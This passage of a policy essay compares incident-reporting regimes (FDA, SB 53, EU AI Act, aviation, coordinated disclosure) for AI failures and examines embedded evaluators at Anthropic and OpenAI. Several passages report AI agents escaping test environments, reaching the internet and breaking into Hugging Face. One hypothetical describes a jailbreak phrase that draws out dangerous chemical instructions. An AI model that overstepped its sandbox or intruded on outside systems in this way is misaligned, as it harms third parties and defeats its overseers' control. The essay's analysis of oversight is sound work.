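FDA inspectors can visit a device manufacturer and compare the complaints in its files with the reports it submitted. A manufacturer that fails to report breaks federal law, and the consequences range from a warning letter to prosecution. In 2018 Olympus, a Japanese maker of endoscopes, pleaded guilty to selling them after failing to file required reports about infections, and paid $85 million. Such cases are rare, and given the hundreds of thousands of late reports, many companies evidently don't expect to be prosecuted.

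| Rules | Who enforces them | Penalties for failing to report |
|---|---|---|
| US device rules | FDA, with the Justice Department for court cases | Warning letter, seizure, injunction, fine or prosecution |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
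| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer expects an incident report to cost it $5 million in legal fees and lost sales, and thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone would discover its silence. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so the expected fine is at most $100,000, and silence would be cheaper even if discovery were certain. Under the EU Act, a developer with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, and a 10% chance of that is an expected fine of $150 million. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, and the calculation leaves out the damage to a company's reputation when the public learns that it hid an incident, which may be the stronger deterrent in California.

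The European Commission can demand documents and test a general-purpose model itself. California has no equivalent of the FDA's routine inspections and relies partly on disclosure. Every three months, large developers must send the state assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, and they may not lie about those risks, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The state also runs a hotline for incidents.

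SB 53 also protects whistleblowers (MultiState, 2025). An employee can know about failures that appear in no filing, as the OpenAI employee who spoke of earlier incidents did. But SB 53's special protections cover only people who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Employees who have noticed a run of smaller escapes, none of them reportable, are in a weaker position, even though they are the people a regulator would most like to hear from.

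Another remedy is to limit how anyone can use a report in court. Device makers can report without admitting that the device was at fault, but a plaintiff can still try to use the report as evidence. Hospitals have stronger protection. Under federal law, private parties generally can't use a hospital's device report in a civil suit unless whoever made the report knew it was false. AI developers facing dozens of lawsuits would want the same protection. Giving it to them would be fair only if it covered the report and left the underlying logs available to the court, because otherwise a company could keep evidence of an injury out of court by reporting the injury.

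### What the public sees

California publishes much less than the FDA does. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public gets a yearly summary without the companies' names. The first summary is not due until 2027. So apart from crash data on self-driving cars, nearly everything the public has read about AI failures has come from companies' own posts, journalists, lawsuits, outside reviewers and volunteer databases.

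The summaries may not contain much, because the act, as published on the legal reference site Counsel Stack, bars the state from including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. If agents escape from a test, other developers most need to know how they got out, but that is a cybersecurity detail. The summaries also cover so few companies that removing a name may not hide much. If a summary said that a large developer's agents had broken into a model-sharing platform, readers would know which developer it meant.

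The secrecy is easier to defend if the state gets a full account. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, which government bodies can then check. The report says California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to build up the organisations that assess AI. *Trust but Verify* develops an idea from the 2025 California report and shares an author with it, Scott Singer, so it isn't an independent endorsement. It also discloses that its contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI, the California office that receives the incident reports, and other places.

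Eight days later, California's government published recommendations that would replace much of the trust with compulsion. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would:

- set baseline safety standards itself, instead of leaving them to companies
- require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment
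- widen incident reporting
- have the power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency

None of this is law yet. Newsom has signed two narrower bills. One creates a framework for organisations that verify AI safety, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. The announcement refers to "dozens" of recent cases in which models escaped their tests and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Very few would have been reportable under SB 53's current definitions.

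### Assessors inside the companies

While legislators decide what to require, the two best-known developers have invited in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a team from METR access like an employee's. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR staff work in its offices, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

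Anthropic could have blocked an earlier METR review, so the newer terms, which give it no veto, are an improvement. But the November assessment was heavily redacted even under the newer terms. METR could give its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had removed evidence, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers learned how much was missing but couldn't check the reasoning.

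OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The published terms are clearest for two of them, Transluce and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers.

| Assessor | Access | What it can publish | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Its conclusions, with no veto | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
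| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Two reports, including questions it couldn't assess | OpenAI can request redactions; statements by employees need confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | One report under its own editorial control | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that are only for internal use |

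*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can choose what to look for within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

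According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will get access to at least one internal model but can't publish results about it. This is a serious gap, because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype. If Transluce had found a warning sign in such a model under these terms, it couldn't have published the finding. The unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone senior will at least see any such finding, but no regulator is listed as a recipient.

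In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and critics compare the current arrangements with that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

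The Slack complaint is important because an assessor who could read staff messages might have connected the message board that some staff had seen in May with the security incident in July. Test results and pre-approved interviews alone probably wouldn't have revealed the connection.

By early December Apollo was complaining in public. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope to be "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. They know about the dispute because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits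 of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) called an essential part of the deal.

In medicine, these assessors most resemble a trial's safety monitoring board, which can also only advise. They are much less like FDA inspectors, whom a manufacturer can't choose or limit to one product. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on every request for more access, though Transluce promises to publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

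There is also a limit to what assessors can verify. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly prove false. This is a good objection to asking an assessor whether a company is safe, but a much weaker objection to having one check incident reports. Somebody with the logs can determine whether an agent left its test environment on 11 July.

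### Reports that could teach misuse

Device reports rarely help anyone do harm. A detailed account of how the stroke tool swapped two results helps other hospitals and is of almost no use to criminals. But an equally detailed account of how a user got a chatbot to explain the production of a nerve agent would show others how to do the same.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described the most extreme case so far (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They then told the public that the weaknesses exist, aren't an immediate threat and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

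Withholding the methods is easy to justify, since the vulnerable systems are still in use and the companies expect to need until the first half of 2027 to finish replacing their own. But without the dates, nobody outside can check Anthropic and OpenAI's claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". There may be a good reason to withhold the dates, such as keeping rivals from seeing how quickly the models are improving, but the statement doesn't give one. The government presumably knows the dates, and an independent inspector could confirm that the report was prompt without publishing them.

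Partial disclosure also has drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption unsettled markets before the statement came out. People who know that something is broken, but not what, may fear the worst. A clear list of what is unaffected helps, and would have helped more at the start of the week.

The cryptography case is an unusual failure report, because the models did what the researchers asked and the flaw was in something other people had built. For ordinary AI failures, a developer can usually separate the facts that readers need from the ones that attackers want, so the risk of teaching misuse is a reason to remove part of a report but seldom a reason to publish nothing. Suppose a trick phrase makes a chatbot give dangerous chemical instructions. The public report could give the model's version, the date,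 the type of danger, how often the phrase worked ("in 18 of 50 attempts") and whether the developer has fixed the problem. The phrase and the chatbot's answers would go only to the regulator, and perhaps to other developers whose models might fall for the same trick.

The company shouldn't have the final say on what counts as dangerous. Readers can't tell from a redaction whether it protects the public or the company, so someone outside the company needs to see the full text and be able to say which.

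### Near misses in aviation

Wei and Heim separate three choices in designing a reporting system: whether reporters are anonymous, how reporting is enforced, and how far a risk must have materialised before it is reported. Device regulators require companies to report under their own names. US aviation also requires reports of accidents, but it adds a confidential channel for near misses, which the device model lacks.

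NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can send in a report. NASA's analysts read it, call the pilot if they need more detail, remove anything that identifies the people involved, and warn the aviation authorities if the hazard seems urgent. The regulator generally won't impose a penalty if the pilot filed within ten days and broke the rules unintentionally, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA can't fine or ground anyone, so pilots have less reason to fear being honest with it.

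A confidential channel for AI incidents would have let the OpenAI employees who saw agents using a message board in late May describe the event to someone outside their team without first deciding whether it was legally reportable. The channel would need a host that doesn't punish companies, such as NIST, and a promise that employers can't retaliate. Companies would still need a quick internal alarm, because agents can do a lot of damage while an analyst is reading a report.

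The main difficulty in keeping reports anonymous is that there are so few companies. Thousands of flights resemble one another, so a report can leave out the pilot's name and airline and still be useful without identifying the flight. Perhaps half a dozen developers run large hacking tests, so a detailed account of one would often identify the company and sometimes the employee. The host could wait until it had several similar reports and publish only what they had in common, but this would delay the warning.

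Some organisations will publish near misses under their own names. METR (2026) described two from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems but failed to get internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they saw nothing sensitive, but it increased its security spending and thought others could learn from the details. As an evaluator that wants companies to be candid, METR had an obvious reason to set an example. Neither episode was very embarrassing, though, and developers are least likely to publish their worst near misses.

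### Flaws in software

Security researchers have a different routine, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a fix, and the two agree on when to publish the details. If the maker does nothing, the researcher can publish anyway after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. With a deadline, the maker has time to respond but can't keep the flaw secret forever.

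Private warnings suit AI failures that someone can reproduce and fix, such as a hole in a test environment. Irregular was running tests for Anthropic, Meta and Google, and a private warning to all its clients would have been more useful than a report to a regulator like those in health care and less risky than a public post. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) advises governments to start with AI security incidents. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, most of whose entries are not about security, so the advice doesn't simply promote McGregor's own project. Security teams also know how to handle such reports.

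The routine works less well when a fix is partial. Programmers can often remove a software flaw completely, whereas retraining a model may only reduce a bad behaviour from 5% of replies to 1%. If a researcher publishes a dangerous prompt after 90 days, it may still work one time in a hundred, and more often on other companies' models. The researcher could instead publish the failure rate at the deadline and keep the prompt's wording private. The weaknesses in cryptography are even harder to handle, because no single maker can issue a fix and thousands of organisations have to replace the affected systems.

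| Failure | Most suitable model | What it would need for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is hurt, or an outsider's systems are damaged | Compulsory device reports | A duty to tell the injured party as well as the regulator |
| Staff notice a dangerous event before it does harm | Aviation's confidential reports | A host with no power to punish, and protection from retaliation |
| A trick or security hole that others can reproduce | Coordinated disclosure | Warnings to other developers, and a rule for prompts that still work |
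| An update makes many replies slightly worse | None of the three | Regular figures by version, since no single event would prompt a report |

Confidential and voluntary channels shouldn't replace compulsory ones for the worst events. A supporter of a federal AI incident database, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, thinks the database would encourage companies to share incidents instead of hiding them. She would still require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and similar events. Aviation has much the same rule, since a pilot can't keep a crash out of the record by reporting it to NASA in confidence.

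One event can also require reports through several channels in turn. At OpenAI, the message board in May was a near miss that belonged in a confidential report. The weakness that let agents reach the internet called for a private warning to anyone with a similar test environment. Once the agents had broken into Hugging Face, reporting should have been mandatory for the company.
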